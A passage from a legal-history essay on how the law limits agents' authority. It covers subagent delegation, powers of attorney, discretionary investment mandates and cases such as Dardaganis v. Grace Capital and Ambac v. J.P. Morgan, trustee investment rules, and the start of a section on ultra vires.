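An agent generally cannot hand some of the work to someone else, because the principal chose this agent and may know nothing about the substitute. Trust law long had a similar rule for trustees.

Kolt describes two exceptions in the third Restatement. An agent can appoint a *subagent*, who does part of the agent's job for the principal, if the principal's words or conduct give the agent reason to believe that the principal consents. An agent can also appoint one in an emergency, if the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. In both cases the agent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, so the principal's consent to the appointment does not protect the agent from a claim if the subagent is careless.

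French law is more lenient than the Restatement toward an agent who had permission to appoint a substitute. Under Article 1994 of the French Civil Code, an agent who had no power to appoint a substitute is liable for the substitute's conduct. If the principal allowed a substitute without naming anyone, the agent is liable only for choosing someone notoriously incapable or insolvent. The principal can sue the substitute directly in either case. The Uniform Act is also more lenient than the Restatement, since an attorney who takes care in choosing and supervising a delegate is not liable for the delegate's conduct.

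In practice, delegation can be hard to distinguish from getting help. Under the Uniform Act, an attorney needs express words to delegate authority, but general words are enough to hire and dismiss a lawyer, an accountant or even a discretionary investment manager. An attorney with no express power to delegate can therefore hire someone to choose all of the principal's investments. Presumably this doesn't count as delegation because the attorney can dismiss the manager and must still look after the principal's affairs as a whole.

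### Giving away the house

Suppose an elderly woman signs a document telling her neighbour to "manage all my affairs". Two years later, the neighbour gives the woman's house to her niece.

A court that applied only section 2.02 would ask what the neighbour reasonably believed. Giving away a house is not normally part of managing someone's affairs, so the neighbour would usually lose. But if the woman had told him many times that she wanted her niece to have the house while she was still alive, he could argue that he knew what she meant by "all my affairs", and a court might accept this.

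Under the Uniform Act, the neighbour would lose without the court examining those conversations, because the document does not mention gifts. Even if it had allowed gifts in general terms, he might still have lost, because the Act limits how much an attorney can give each person unless the document provides otherwise. He would have to restore the value of the woman's property and repay certain legal costs. The gift would also fail under the English rule in *Reckitt* and under article 1988 in France.

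The American and French lists differ on a sale at full market price. If the document gave the neighbour authority to do everything the woman could do, the Uniform Act would allow him to sell the house. French law would not, because selling is an owner's act and he has no express mandate to sell. The Uniform Act is mainly concerned with loss of value, and a fair sale leaves the woman with money in place of the house. The French rule also protects her choice to own a house rather than money, but it makes the mandate less useful if she suddenly needs to pay for care.

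An express-grant rule will sometimes defeat the principal's wishes, as it would if the woman had meant her niece to have the house. That drawback seems acceptable for gifts. The woman could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence to the document. Without the rule, a court might have to reconstruct her wishes after her death from the testimony of people who had gained from the gift.

Many of the reserved acts are hard to undo. A niece who has been given a house, for example, can sell it and spend the money. Gifts and loans also give an attorney an easy way to benefit at the principal's expense. Delegation may cause the principal no loss at first, but it changes the mandate by letting someone the principal did not choose make the decisions. Changing a trust or a beneficiary similarly replaces the principal's plan with the attorney's.

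These reasons are strongest when the principal can no longer correct a mistake. At common law an agent's authority normally ends when the principal permanently loses mental capacity and the agent learns of it, but a written document can keep it in force, which leaves the agent with nobody to ask. In France, people can sign a mandate in advance in case they lose capacity. Under Article 490 of the French Civil Code, general words in such a mandate do cover sales and other acts that a court-appointed guardian could carry out, because the principal will not be able to grant a new power later. But the agent needs a judge's permission to make a gift.

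## Discretionary investment mandates and their guidelines

Pension trustees who hire a professional to invest their fund normally set limits in advance, in a schedule to the contract called the *investment guidelines*. Within those limits, the manager chooses what to buy and sell without asking them. The woman who told her neighbour to "manage all my affairs" handed over just as many decisions without writing down any limits, so he, and later a court, had to work out which acts she meant.

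The Investment Association's *Model Discretionary Investment Management Agreement* (2021) is a template from the trade body for British investment managers. It has 42 clauses, but the schedule for the guidelines contains only drafting notes, because each client must supply its own limits. NAPF (2015), a guide that the National Association of Pension Funds wrote with the law firm CMS, explains this kind of contract from the trustees' side. It reported that few managers used the Association's standard form at the time, and that most preferred their own versions, which were often more favourable to managers.

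### What the manager may do

Clause 5 of the model gives the manager full authority to invest the portfolio in line with the guidelines, "without prior reference to the Client". The listed powers include buying and selling, currency trades and, finally, "any kind of transaction or arrangement". The manager acts as the client's agent, so its trades bind the client.

Other clauses narrow this authority. The manager cannot lend the client's shares unless the guidelines allow it, and cannot borrow on the client's account except for short-term overdrafts to cover problems such as a trade that fails to settle. These limits are close to the rule in *Bryant* that a power to borrow must be express, except that here the parties wrote them into the contract themselves.

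The client can also send the manager specific instructions at any time. The manager must either follow them or promptly explain why not, for example because they are ambiguous or might break the law. The manager must always act with the care and skill reasonably expected of a professional in its position.

The rules on delegation resemble the subagent rules. The manager can let another company in its own group make investment decisions, but needs the client's written consent before an outside firm does so. NAPF advises trustees to require their consent whenever the manager wants to delegate most of its discretion, since otherwise a firm they never appointed could manage their money.

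### What the guidelines contain

Guidelines usually begin with an objective, such as steady income or growth over ten years. They often also name a *benchmark*, a market index or interest rate that the client will judge the results against. Neither is a promise, and under the Investment Association's model the manager gives no assurance that the portfolio will meet its objective or even keep its value.

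The restrictions come next. A client might permit only shares and highly rated bonds, cap shares at 50 per cent of the portfolio and cap any one company at 5 per cent. It might also limit overall risk and set rules for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset or price. NAPF adds currency management and liquidity, meaning how quickly the manager could turn the portfolio into cash.

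Trustees have to copy any restrictions from their pension scheme's own rules into the guidelines. Under clause 21, the manager can assume that the guidelines contain every restriction that applies. If the trustees forget to mention that their scheme bans share lending, they are responsible for the omission.

### Custody, reports and changes

A *custodian*, not the manager, holds the client's assets. The custodian is usually a bank that the client has chosen. It carries out the trades that the manager orders and keeps the official records of the portfolio, so the client does not have to rely on the manager's word for what the portfolio contains. This makes it hard for a manager to steal assets or report ones that do not exist. It does much less to stop a manager from buying the wrong assets, because the client tells the custodian to follow the manager's orders.

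The client learns what the manager has done from quarterly or monthly statements. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the manager does not report individual trades. According to NAPF, trustees also commonly ask the manager for a yearly statement confirming that it has kept to the guidelines.

Under the model, both parties must agree in writing to change the guidelines. NAPF prefers to let the trustees change them by written notice alone. The difference matters most when a worried client wants a tighter limit, because under the model the manager could refuse. The client would still have a strong threat, since it can end the contract on the day it gives notice. A manager who wants to leave must give longer notice, so that the client has time to find a replacement. The model's suggested periods are 30, 60 or 90 business days, and NAPF suggests at least three months.

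Under the model's suggested wording, when the client dismisses the manager, the manager stops making new investments from 5pm on the next business day and is no longer responsible for keeping to the guidelines. The client then has to monitor the limits itself until the contract ends, which may be weeks later.

### Checks before and after a trade

Suppose the guidelines cap equities (shares) at 50 per cent of a £100 million portfolio. The portfolio holds £48 million of equities and £52 million of bonds, and the manager wants to sell £3 million of bonds to buy equities. A check before the trade calculates that equities would rise to 51 per cent, so the manager must cancel the order or reduce it to £2 million. Software can run this kind of check on any limit that the client has expressed as a number or a list.

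Other questions that come up before a purchase need a person to answer them. The Fifth Circuit's *Laborers National Pension Fund v. Northern Trust Quantitative Advisors, Inc* (1999) describes how one bank handled an unfamiliar mortgage investment in 1991. The bank's head of fixed income, Tom Pierce, consulted the client's guidelines, read about the investment and talked to brokers. He also used a computer to simulate how the client's portfolio would perform if interest rates changed. A review committee at the bank approved this type of investment for the client's account before he bought any.

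A check after the trade uses the actual holdings and current prices. It can catch errors that the first check missed and changes that the manager didn't order, such as a fall in a bond's credit rating. Clients can also hire their own monitors, as the trustees in the Fifth Circuit case did when they had a separate firm check whether the bank followed the guidelines.

If a purchase turns out to have broken the guidelines, the manager must tell the client and try to correct the breach as soon as reasonably practicable. The model allows the manager to trade with the portfolio for this purpose, so the manager can buy the forbidden asset from the client.

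### When the market crosses the limit

Now suppose that nobody trades and equities rise by 15 per cent. The £48 million becomes £55.2 million and the whole portfolio is worth £107.2 million, so equities make up 51.5 per cent. To get back to 50 per cent, the manager would have to sell £1.6 million of equities and buy bonds.

Under clause 7 of the model, this is not a breach. The clause tests an investment on the day of purchase and excuses the manager for events outside its reasonable control, including price movements and withdrawals by the client. The manager must still tell the client what has happened and make reasonable efforts to "address such breach", but it is unclear whether the second duty covers an excess that the clause does not count as a breach. NAPF urges trustees to settle the point in advance. They can require the manager to return to the limit as soon as possible, leave the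 decision to the manager, or reserve it for themselves.

The excuse covers only existing holdings. Each new purchase must itself comply with the limit, so at 51.5 per cent the manager could not buy even £1,000 more of equities.

The table compares the rise with two other ways of crossing the limit. It assumes that the portfolio originally cost £100 million and that the guidelines use market values.

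| Event | Equity share at market value | Equity share at cost | Treatment under the Investment Association model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equities rise 15 per cent | 51.5% | 48% | No breach, but the manager must tell the client |
| The manager sells £3m of bonds and buys equities | 51% | 51% | Breach, which the manager must report and try to correct |
| The client withdraws £10m, and the manager sells bonds to pay it | 53.3% | 53.3% | Probably no breach, but the manager must tell the client |

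The client's exposure to a fall in share prices is much the same in all three cases. The rules differ because the manager chose the purchase but not the price rise. A cap that applied at every moment would also force the manager to sell after each rise, and the client would pay the dealing costs. But if the manager has no duty to sell, the portfolio can drift far above the limit. If equities doubled while bonds stayed flat, equities would make up 65 per cent of the portfolio without a breach.

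Withdrawals are harder to classify. The manager cannot control when the client takes money out, but can usually choose whether to sell bonds or equities to raise it. A New York court decided a dispute of this kind in 1987.

### The fur workers' pension fund

The Retirement Fund of the Fur Manufacturing Industry provided pensions for about 5,000 people. In August 1981 its trustees gave between $10 million and $11 million to Grace Capital, a firm run by H. David Grace. The four-page contract had one page of guidelines, and the firm promised "strict conformity" with them. The guidelines limited common stocks to 25 per cent of the portfolio, measured at cost. The trustees raised the limit to 35 per cent in May 1982 and to 50 per cent that September. Both times, the firm had already exceeded the old limit.

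By June 1983 equities had reached 54 per cent of the portfolio. In January 1984, with the figure at 70 per cent, Grace asked for a higher limit, and the trustees refused. The proportion kept rising, to 79 per cent in late September, shortly before the trustees dismissed the firm. The equities had shown an unrealised gain of about $1 million in June 1983 but by then showed an unrealised loss of more than $3 million.

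The trustees sued under ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefit plans, which requires those who manage a plan's money to follow its governing documents. Grace argued that the trustees' cash withdrawals had raised the percentage held in stocks, and that he had no duty to sell stocks in response. Judge Robert Sweet of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York disagreed in *Dardaganis v. Grace Capital, Inc.* (1987). The guideline limited the stocks "held" as well as those bought, so Grace had to sell if a withdrawal took him over the limit. The Investment Association's model would probably have excused any excess caused only by withdrawals.

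Grace also pointed to the trustees' silence. At least every quarter, they received reports from which they could calculate the percentage. By his account, he telephoned three of them after they refused the higher limit, and none suggested he start selling. Together with the two earlier increases, this is a respectable argument that he thought the trustees didn't mind. Judge Sweet accepted that their conduct might have waived the limit under New York contract law. But the limit protected the pensioners, and under ERISA the trustees could not give up that protection by failing to enforce it.

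In *Dardaganis v. Grace Capital Inc* (1989), Grace argued on appeal that a manager should be liable only for imprudent investments. The Second Circuit held that following the plan's documents was a separate duty, so it did not matter whether the investments had seemed prudent. The court also rejected his claim that the industry treats percentage limits as rough guides, at least when a manager exceeds them by so much for so long. It left open whether a small excess would make a manager liable.

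The trustees claimed more than $4.6 million, the whole fall in the value of the equities, while Grace argued that there was no loss because the fund as a whole had grown. Judge Sweet instead compared the fund's actual results with what it would have earned if Grace had kept equities at 50 per cent and put the rest in the fund's other investments.

*Dardaganis v. Grace Capital Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1988) describes how an actuary calculated the loss for the trustees. Equities had averaged 69.23 per cent of the portfolio, 19.23 points above the 50 per cent limit. She divided 19.23 by 69.23 and treated the result, 27.78 per cent, as the excess fraction of every shareholding. The loss on the excess was $1,015,944. The eventual judgment, with interest, was for $1,507,174.

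The fund lost nearly $1.2 million on one of these stocks, Oak Industries. Oak's managers faced allegations of fraud, and Grace argued that the stock should not count towards the damages. Judge Sweet replied that fraud by a company's managers is one of the risks of owning shares, and that the trustees had set the limit to contain those risks. Grace had to pay for the part of this loss that came from exceeding the limit too.

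The Second Circuit upheld the ruling that Grace was personally liable along with his firm, but it vacated the $1,507,174 judgment. It sent back the question of whether the trustees had agreed, as Grace claimed, not to count some preferred stock (shares that usually pay a fixed dividend) toward the limit. Excluding that stock, which made up about 4 per cent of the portfolio, would reduce the damages, but Grace would still have exceeded the limit.

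A client using the Investment Association's model would have to prove more than these trustees did. Clause 22 makes the manager liable only for losses that result directly from negligence, wilful default or fraud, although the manager's duties under financial regulation remain. Exceeding a known limit for sixteen months would presumably meet that test, but an honest mistake might not. NAPF notes that contracts often extend the manager's liability to any breach of the agreement, which seems better for a client who cares about its investment limits.

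### A stop-loss that did not stop the losses

*Rocker v Full Circle Asset Management*, decided by the English High Court in 2017, concerned limits more complex than a cap on equities. Rocker, an experienced businessman, invested about £1.5 million in May 2009 in a portfolio designed to profit from falling share prices. When he withdrew his money in March 2014, £681,443 remained (Expert Evidence, *David Rocker v Full Circle Asset Management*, 2017).

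The firm had promised a "stop loss" policy. Rocker understood this to mean that the firm would sell any investment that fell by a set amount. With a 5 per cent stop-loss, for example, it would sell a holding bought for £100,000 when the value fell to £95,000. The firm argued that the trigger was only an alert, after which its managers would review the investment and decide whether to keep it.

*Rocker v. Full Circle Asset Management Ltd*, a case note by the law firm Dentons published on Mondaq, explains why Rocker won on this point. Mr Justice Morris found that the promise was a term of the contract and that "stop loss" ordinarily means an automatic or nearly automatic sale. Full Circle broke the contract each time it failed to sell an investment that had fallen by 5 per cent. Its version of the term would have let it decide whether to sell after such a fall, which was the discretion the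 client had contracted to remove.

The parties had also agreed that the portfolio's risk would be "medium". To check this risk level, the court used risk scores for each asset and for the whole portfolio. The judge accepted that such scoring is inexact and that a range of scores could be reasonable, but he found that the portfolio had been too risky in nine monthly periods before June 2012. In that month the firm reassessed Rocker as a "medium high" risk client. The new paperwork widened the mandate, so the judge accepted that there was no breach of the risk limit afterwards.

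Rocker's third argument was that the firm should have held a mix of assets similar to the benchmark index named in the contract. The judge rejected this, holding that the benchmark was there to measure performance. The original benchmark had been the Bank of England's base rate, and Rocker's own expert did not think this had obliged the firm to keep everything in cash.

As in *Dardaganis*, the manager wanted the court to trace the loss to particular trades, and the court refused because the manager's own breach had made an exact answer impossible. Rocker could therefore recover his losses for the whole of each period in which the portfolio was too risky. But he could not recover the profit he would have made if the portfolio had followed the benchmark, because the firm had never agreed to that. The judge left the parties to work out the final figure.

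### An investment that nobody had banned

The Laborers National Pension Fund had about $1 billion and several managers. One of them was American National Bank, whose checks included simulations and a review committee. In September 1991 the bank spent $11 million of the fund's money on interest-only securities. The owner of such a security receives part of the interest on a group of home mortgages, but none of the principal. If a homeowner repays early, the interest on that loan stops. When interest rates fell sharply in 1992, many homeowners refinanced. The bank sold the securities in September 1992 for $4.2 million.

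The guidelines listed prohibited investments, including stock options and commodities, but not interest-only securities. Bonds had to be federal agency debt or carry one of the top three credit ratings. Under a separate statement of the fund's philosophy, investments "should preserve the principal" with "minimal risk". The trustees argued that this ruled out an investment that could lose most of its value in a year. The trial judge agreed that the purchase did not fit the guidelines and awarded $7,161,549.

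The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision and found no violation of the guidelines "or their spirit". The securities had the highest credit rating when the bank bought them. The philosophy statement also told the trustees to diversify into stocks and property. These can lose principal too, so the statement could not imply a ban on every investment with that risk. Another of the fund's managers had bought interest-only securities under the same guidelines, and the firm that monitored compliance for the trustees had considered them permissible.

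The court also held that the trial judge was wrong to assess the securities in isolation, because under modern regulations an investment is assessed as part of the whole portfolio. The securities made up 6.5 per cent of the bonds that the bank managed for the fund. They tend to gain value when interest rates rise and ordinary bonds lose value, and the bank had bought them partly to protect against such a rise.

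This was a fair reading of the documents, and the court took their general aims seriously. But the decision shows how much depends on how a client writes its restrictions. In *Ezekiel*, silence in the document counted against the attorney. The labourers' trustees had given full discretion with a list of exceptions, so interest-only securities, a recent invention that nobody had thought to list, were permitted. The trustees added them to the list in 1994.

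### Losing money inside the percentages

An express percentage in the guidelines might seem to protect a manager even better than silence can. J.P. Morgan Investment Management argued this before the New York Appellate Division, First Department, in *Ambac Assur. UK Ltd. v J.P. Morgan Inv. Mgt., Inc* (2011). In 2006 it had taken on $1.65 billion to manage for Ballantyne, a company set up to reinsure life insurance policies. The guidelines called for "reasonable income while providing a high level of safety of capital" and allowed up to 60 per cent in securities backed by home equity loans and up to 50 per cent in certain mortgage-backed securities.

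By January 2007 the manager held about 59 per cent in the first kind and 30 per cent in the second. Each holding was within its limit, but together they amounted to almost nine-tenths of the money, all in loans to homeowners. When the American housing market collapsed, the accounts lost a reported $1 billion. Ambac, which had guaranteed Ballantyne's debts, had to pay and sued the manager.

Ambac conceded that the manager had kept to the percentages, but complained that it had continued to hold these securities while its parent bank, J.P. Morgan Chase, was selling similar ones. According to a magazine article, the parent's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had warned in October 2006 that subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) "could go up in smoke". The manager replied that it had followed the specific limits Ambac had chosen to achieve its objective. The trial court agreed and dismissed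 the case.

The appeal court reinstated it. The court reasoned that the limit was a maximum and that the contract did not require the manager to hold any of these securities. If keeping below 60 per cent were always enough, a manager could ignore a known danger and the promise to seek safety would mean nothing. The court contrasted an earlier case in which the contract required the manager to put $18 million into emerging-market debt and the client had accepted that he might lose all of it.

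Clients may use this reasoning to sue over every bad year, since any large loss looks unsafe afterwards. The court tried to prevent this by requiring that the manager's conduct be "egregiously at odds" with the objective, so a client still cannot sue merely because the manager failed to achieve it. The contract also limited liability to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The manager argued that it had been deciding whether the securities would recover, which is a normal part of managing them. The court did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the case, but it was ruling only on whether Ambac could proceed and had to assume that Ambac's allegations were true.

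### Measuring a breach and judging a manager

Guidelines work best when a breach can be shown by arithmetic. The fur workers' trustees established liability without a trial because Grace's own reports contained the figures. The labourers' trustees needed a trial and expert witnesses to challenge the bank's judgement, and they still lost on appeal. Ambac had to appeal to continue with its claim. The risk scores in *Rocker* fall between these cases because they were numbers but depended on experts' opinions about how risky each asset was.

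A measurable limit can also restrict the damage from bad judgement without anyone having to prove that the judgement was bad. Grace may have been sure that his stocks would recover, but at 50 per cent the fund would have lost less if he was wrong. But the limit has to measure the right risk. Ballantyne's guidelines counted two kinds of housing debt separately, even though the same fall in house prices could damage both. Ambac also relied on a Delaware insurance law that capped obligations secured by mortgages at 50 per cent in total, and the appeal court allowed that claim to go ahead as well.

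Within the mandate's limits, the client depends on the manager's general duties of care and loyalty, and English clients have rarely won claims for breach of those duties. In 2014 Mr Justice Walker held that the manager of the Arch Cru funds had been negligent and had broken its fiduciary duty by causing the funds to invest in a student accommodation business. Fountain Court Chambers' *Richard Coleman QC and Giles Wheeler achieve successful outcome* (2014) calls this one of the rare English decisions against a fund manager over its management of a client's portfolio. That description comes from the winning barristers' chambers, but the case also involved dishonesty by the manager's chief executive, so it offers limited hope to a client whose manager acted honestly but unwisely.

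A client who no longer trusts the manager's judgement can take back control of investment decisions. In December 2007, after heavy losses, Ballantyne's guidelines changed so that J.P. Morgan needed approval from both Ballantyne and Ambac before buying or selling anything. This left the manager little discretion, but the accounts still held the mortgage securities it had bought. Ballantyne dismissed J.P. Morgan in October 2008.

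## From lists of permitted investments to professional judgement

Ballantyne and the pension trustees could choose their own investment limits, but for much of the past three centuries the law set them for many other trustees. A trustee owns property for the benefit of other people, the *beneficiaries*, on terms usually set by the *settlor*, the person who provided the property. Unless those terms gave wider powers, trustees in many places could buy only approved kinds of investment and had to choose investments themselves. English and American law have since dropped most of these restrictions.

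### Harvard College v. Amory

The English restrictions on trustees' investments followed the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when South Sea Company shares fell by about 87 per cent within weeks. *The diminishing role of fiduciary law in discretionary portfolio management* (Cripps, 2022) describes how some court officials had borrowed money that litigants had paid into court, used it to buy the shares, and then could not repay it. The restrictions were severe, and many lasted in some form until about 2000.

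Massachusetts took a different approach in *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830). John McLean had left $50,000 to trustees, who were to pay the income to his widow and, after her death, divide the capital between Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital. The trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies, and the shares then lost much of their value. Harvard and the hospital argued that such shares were too risky for a trust and that the trustees should make up the loss.

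The court disagreed, and Justice Samuel Putnam held that trustees should observe how people of "prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" when investing for the long term rather than speculating. He doubted that any type of investment was safe enough to be made the rule for trustees, writing "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard." McLean's will had expressly let the trustees buy shares at their discretion, so the case was easier to decide than its later fame suggests.

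Many other states used lists of permitted investments. New York's highest court held in 1869 that trustees should not buy company shares without the settlor's permission, and legislatures wrote "legal lists" made up mainly of government bonds and mortgages. The Massachusetts approach spread widely only in the twentieth century, with help from the Model Prudent Man Act. The American Bankers Association drafted that act in the 1940s (Langbein 2007).

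Britain loosened its own list in the Trustee Investments Act 1961. Trustees could put up to half of a fund into company shares if the companies met tests such as having paid a dividend in each of the previous five years. The other half had to stay in safer assets such as government bonds.

Anyone can check a purchase against a list of permitted investments, but the list protects beneficiaries only from the risks its authors had in mind. If a trustee buys a permitted government bond for £100,000 and the government repays that sum in full after ten years of 5 per cent annual inflation, the money will buy only what about £61,000 bought at the start.

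### Judging the whole portfolio

The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute for American states, replaced the lists with a general standard. *Prudent investing of trust assets* (2006), a blog post on the reform, reported that 49 states had adopted it. Under the Act, courts assess a trustee's decisions about particular assets "not in isolation, but in the context of the trust portfolio as a whole". They also consider whether the overall strategy's risk and return objectives suit the trust. The trustee must normally diversify the trust's investments.

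The reason for looking at the whole portfolio comes from financial theory. Suppose an oil company's shares gain 30 per cent in years when oil prices rise and lose 10 per cent in years when they fall, while an airline's shares do the opposite. Either holding alone is risky, but a trust with equal amounts of both earns 10 per cent either way. Real shares do not offset each other this exactly, but a court that examined the oil shares alone would still miss why the trustee bought them. The Fifth Circuit used similar reasoning when it assessed the labourers' interest-only securities together with their other bonds.

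The Act therefore bars no type of asset outright. A trustee could put 2 per cent of a large trust into new technology companies, but putting everything into one of them would almost always be imprudent. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Property Code Chapter 117 Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003) also requires courts to judge trustees on the facts at the time of the decision, "not by hindsight".

England made a similar change with the *Trustee Act 2000*. Section 3 lets trustees make any kind of investment they could make if they owned the assets outright. That power excludes land, but section 8 lets them buy land in the United Kingdom, so the main default restriction is on buying land abroad. Trustees must consider whether each investment suits the trust and whether the trust needs to diversify, review the investments from time to time, and normally take advice.

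Settlors can still impose their own restrictions, but under section 7, no restriction in a trust document made before 3 August 1961 limits the new power. For example, if a settlor wrote "government bonds only" in 1950, the trustees can now buy shares. For these older trusts, Parliament removed the settlors' limits as well as its own.

### Handing over the decision

Trustees with such wide powers need investment skill, and many have none. Yet in 1959 the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Trusts still stated that "A trustee cannot properly delegate to another power to select investments." Trustees could hire an adviser but had to make the final decision. A Washington court had held in 1927 that a trustee who delegated was responsible for any loss, even without proof that the delegation had caused it.

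Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, criticised the rule against delegating investment decisions while leading the drafting of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act. He accepted that trustees should not hand over the whole trust, because that would let them effectively resign without the court permission they need. But he thought this did not justify stopping them from hiring someone to choose shares. In practice, many trustees simply approved whatever their adviser recommended, like the brokerage customers who approved every trade while the broker made the decisions. In a lawsuit over a bad investment, the court then had to decide whether the trustee had formed an independent opinion. Langbein thought it more useful to ask whether the trustee had chosen, instructed and supervised the adviser carefully.

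American legislatures had already begun to drop the rule. By 1994, 34 states and the District of Columbia had adopted a 1972 model law that let charities' governing boards delegate investment decisions. ERISA, the federal pension statute under which the fur workers' trustees sued, had allowed pension plans to do so since 1974.

Section 9 of the 1994 Act extended this freedom to private trustees, subject to conditions. Under the Rhode Island Legislature's *Rhode Island Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, which follows the model, trustees may delegate those investment and management functions that a prudent trustee with comparable skills could properly delegate in the circumstances. They must use reasonable care, skill and caution in:

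- selecting the agent;
- setting the scope and terms of the delegation, in line with the purposes and terms of the trust;
- periodically reviewing what the agent does, to monitor both performance and compliance with those terms.

The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms. A trustee who has met the conditions is not liable for the agent's decisions. The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) adds a duty to inquire into the agent's experience, past performance, insurance and professional licences.

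### The written policy statement

Section 11 of the English Act lets the trustees of a private trust delegate any function except those on a short list. They must decide for themselves who receives trust property and whether payments come out of income or capital. They also cannot delegate the power to appoint a trustee, or any power that another law or the trust document gives them to delegate functions or appoint someone to hold the assets. For charities, the Act lists the functions that trustees can delegate, and investment is one of them. No trustees can use section 11 to appoint a beneficiary as their agent.

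Section 15 adds conditions for *asset management*, which covers investing trust money and buying, managing or selling trust property:

- The agreement with the agent must be in writing, or there must be written evidence of it.
- Before appointing the agent, the trustees must prepare a *policy statement*, which gives guidance on how the agent should carry out these functions. It too must be in writing or have written evidence.
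- The trustees must write the guidance with a view to ensuring that the agent acts in the best interests of the trust.
- The agreement must include a term that the agent will secure compliance with the policy statement, or with any later version that replaces it.

The official commentary on the *Trustee Act 2000* notes that agency agreements generally do not have to be in writing. The fourth condition also lets trustees tighten the policy without the manager's consent, which clients cannot do under the Investment Association's model.

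Three other terms are allowed only if they are reasonably necessary: those that let the agent appoint a substitute, limit the agent's liability, or let the agent act despite a possible conflict of interest. The Association's clause limiting the manager's liability probably falls under this rule, but accepting it is presumably necessary if every suitable manager insists on such a clause.

After the appointment, trustees must keep the arrangement under review. They must check whether the manager is following the policy statement, revise the statement if necessary, and consider whether to give directions or dismiss the manager. They are liable for the manager's mistakes only if they were careless in making the appointment or reviewing it. Schedule 1 of the *Trustee Act 2000* also requires them to take care in preparing the policy statement.

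The Act does not specify how detailed the statement must be. "Seek a steady income at moderate risk" might count as guidance, although it would leave the manager free to do almost anything. If the trustees forget to write a statement, they are in breach, but the manager's appointment remains valid under section 24.

Pension trustees cannot use these sections to delegate investment decisions, because a separate statute, the Pensions Act 1995, governs how they do so.

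### Narrower mandates

Cripps, a solicitor in the City of London for 35 years, argues that professional managers have meanwhile lost discretion. Before the 1980s, detailed written contracts for managing wealth were unusual in Britain, and most written contracts did little more than make the manager the client's agent and set the fees and dealing costs. In 1988, new rules required managers to give every client a written statement of the main terms.

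Today's mandates often limit the risk of the whole portfolio as well as the size of each holding. One common measure of that risk is *value at risk*. A portfolio with a one-year value at risk of 20 per cent at the 5 per cent level has an estimated 5 per cent chance of losing at least 20 per cent of its value in a year. According to Cripps, the daily risk report for a typical retail fund contains more than a dozen other measures.

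Supervision has also become easier. The fur workers' trustees had to work out Grace's percentages from periodic reports, whereas computers now let professional investors check a portfolio almost instantly. Some managers set themselves tighter limits than the mandate requires. A firm with a 5 per cent cap on any one holding might make its staff ask permission to exceed 4.5 per cent, partly to avoid explaining a breach to the regulator.

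Cripps adds that many investors now choose funds that copy a market index. The manager of such a fund has little discretion, and even a small departure from the index is obvious. The popularity of these funds is good evidence that managers make fewer decisions overall, but weaker evidence that clients have tightened the mandates of managers who still choose investments.

Mandates have become broader in some respects. Managers can invest in many countries that were effectively closed to small foreign investors until the late twentieth century, and standard contracts still include a catch-all power. A manager may therefore have a wider choice of assets but less freedom over how much of each to buy and how much risk to take.

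### Regulation in place of loyalty

Cripps's main subject is the fiduciary duty of loyalty. Traditionally, a manager could not act with a conflict of interest or keep a profit from its role unless the client gave fully informed consent. The more flexible rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, let a manager act despite a conflict if it takes steps to treat the client fairly, and keep some profits if the client is at no risk of loss. Management contracts incorporate these rules.

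The regulator also does most of the enforcement. At Aviva Investors, weak controls let employees wait to see how trades performed before allocating them, so they could give the successful ones to funds that paid higher performance fees. Favouring one client over another in this way is plainly disloyal, but it was the FCA that dealt with it, fining the firm £17.6 million in 2015. The firm also paid £132 million in compensation. An ombudsman handles most complaints from ordinary investors and decides what is fair without being bound by the law.

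Cripps concludes that managers still owe fiduciary duties, which a contract can modify but not exclude. But in practice regulation has "all but superseded" these duties, since a client would rarely recover more for disloyalty than for breach of contract. Cripps doubts that this has made investors safer.

Managers are still subject to many general rules. The FCA's handbook runs to more than 10,000 pages and still includes lists of permitted investments for funds sold to the public.

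### How strong the evidence is

These histories suggest a pattern in which general legal prohibitions loosened while the limits written for each client became more detailed.

The evidence for the first half is strong for trustees, because the old and new rules are on record. But practice changed less than the law did. Langbein points out that well-drafted American trusts had long allowed delegation, so the old rule mainly affected people with bad lawyers or no lawyer. The admission is credible because Langbein was drafting the reform. Cripps similarly reports that English trust documents routinely gave wider investment powers long before 2000. Lists of permitted investments still govern retail funds, so the loosening did not extend to every kind of investor.

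The second half is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The 1988 rules and section 15 show that written terms became compulsory for more clients, not that the terms became stricter. Cripps relies largely on personal experience of drafting these contracts to show that they grew more detailed, and admits that "evidence is scarce" about when risk management reached Britain. The fur workers' single page of guidelines from 1981 fits the account, but it is only one American contract. A proper test would compare large samples of mandates from different decades.

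It is also unclear whether the two changes are connected. Private trusts have always been a small part of the British investment market, so most of the clients whose mandates became more detailed were probably never subject to the old lists. The clearest link is section 15, under which trustees who use their new freedom to delegate investment decisions must first write a policy for the manager.

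## Ultra vires: how limits on company purpose were imposed and then weakened

For much of the nineteenth century, the law treated a company that acted outside its purpose more harshly than a trustee who bought a forbidden investment. The trustee had to make good any loss but the purchase usually remained valid, whereas the company's contract could be void, so neither side could enforce it. This ultra vires rule reached its strictest form in England in 1875. Within fifteen years, English lawyers were writing purpose clauses that excluded almost nothing, and legislatures in Britain and America have since removed most of what remained of the rule.

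### Charters that named a purpose

In the early United States, people who wanted to form a corporation had to petition the state legislature for a *special charter*, an act that created that one corporation. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (Pollman, 2021) describes these charters as a collaboration in which private founders proposed an activity and the legislature decided whether to allow it and on what terms. For instance, the 1807 charter of the Phoenix Insurance Company of New York listed the kinds of insurance the company could sell, including fire insurance, marine insurance and cover for goods travelling inland.

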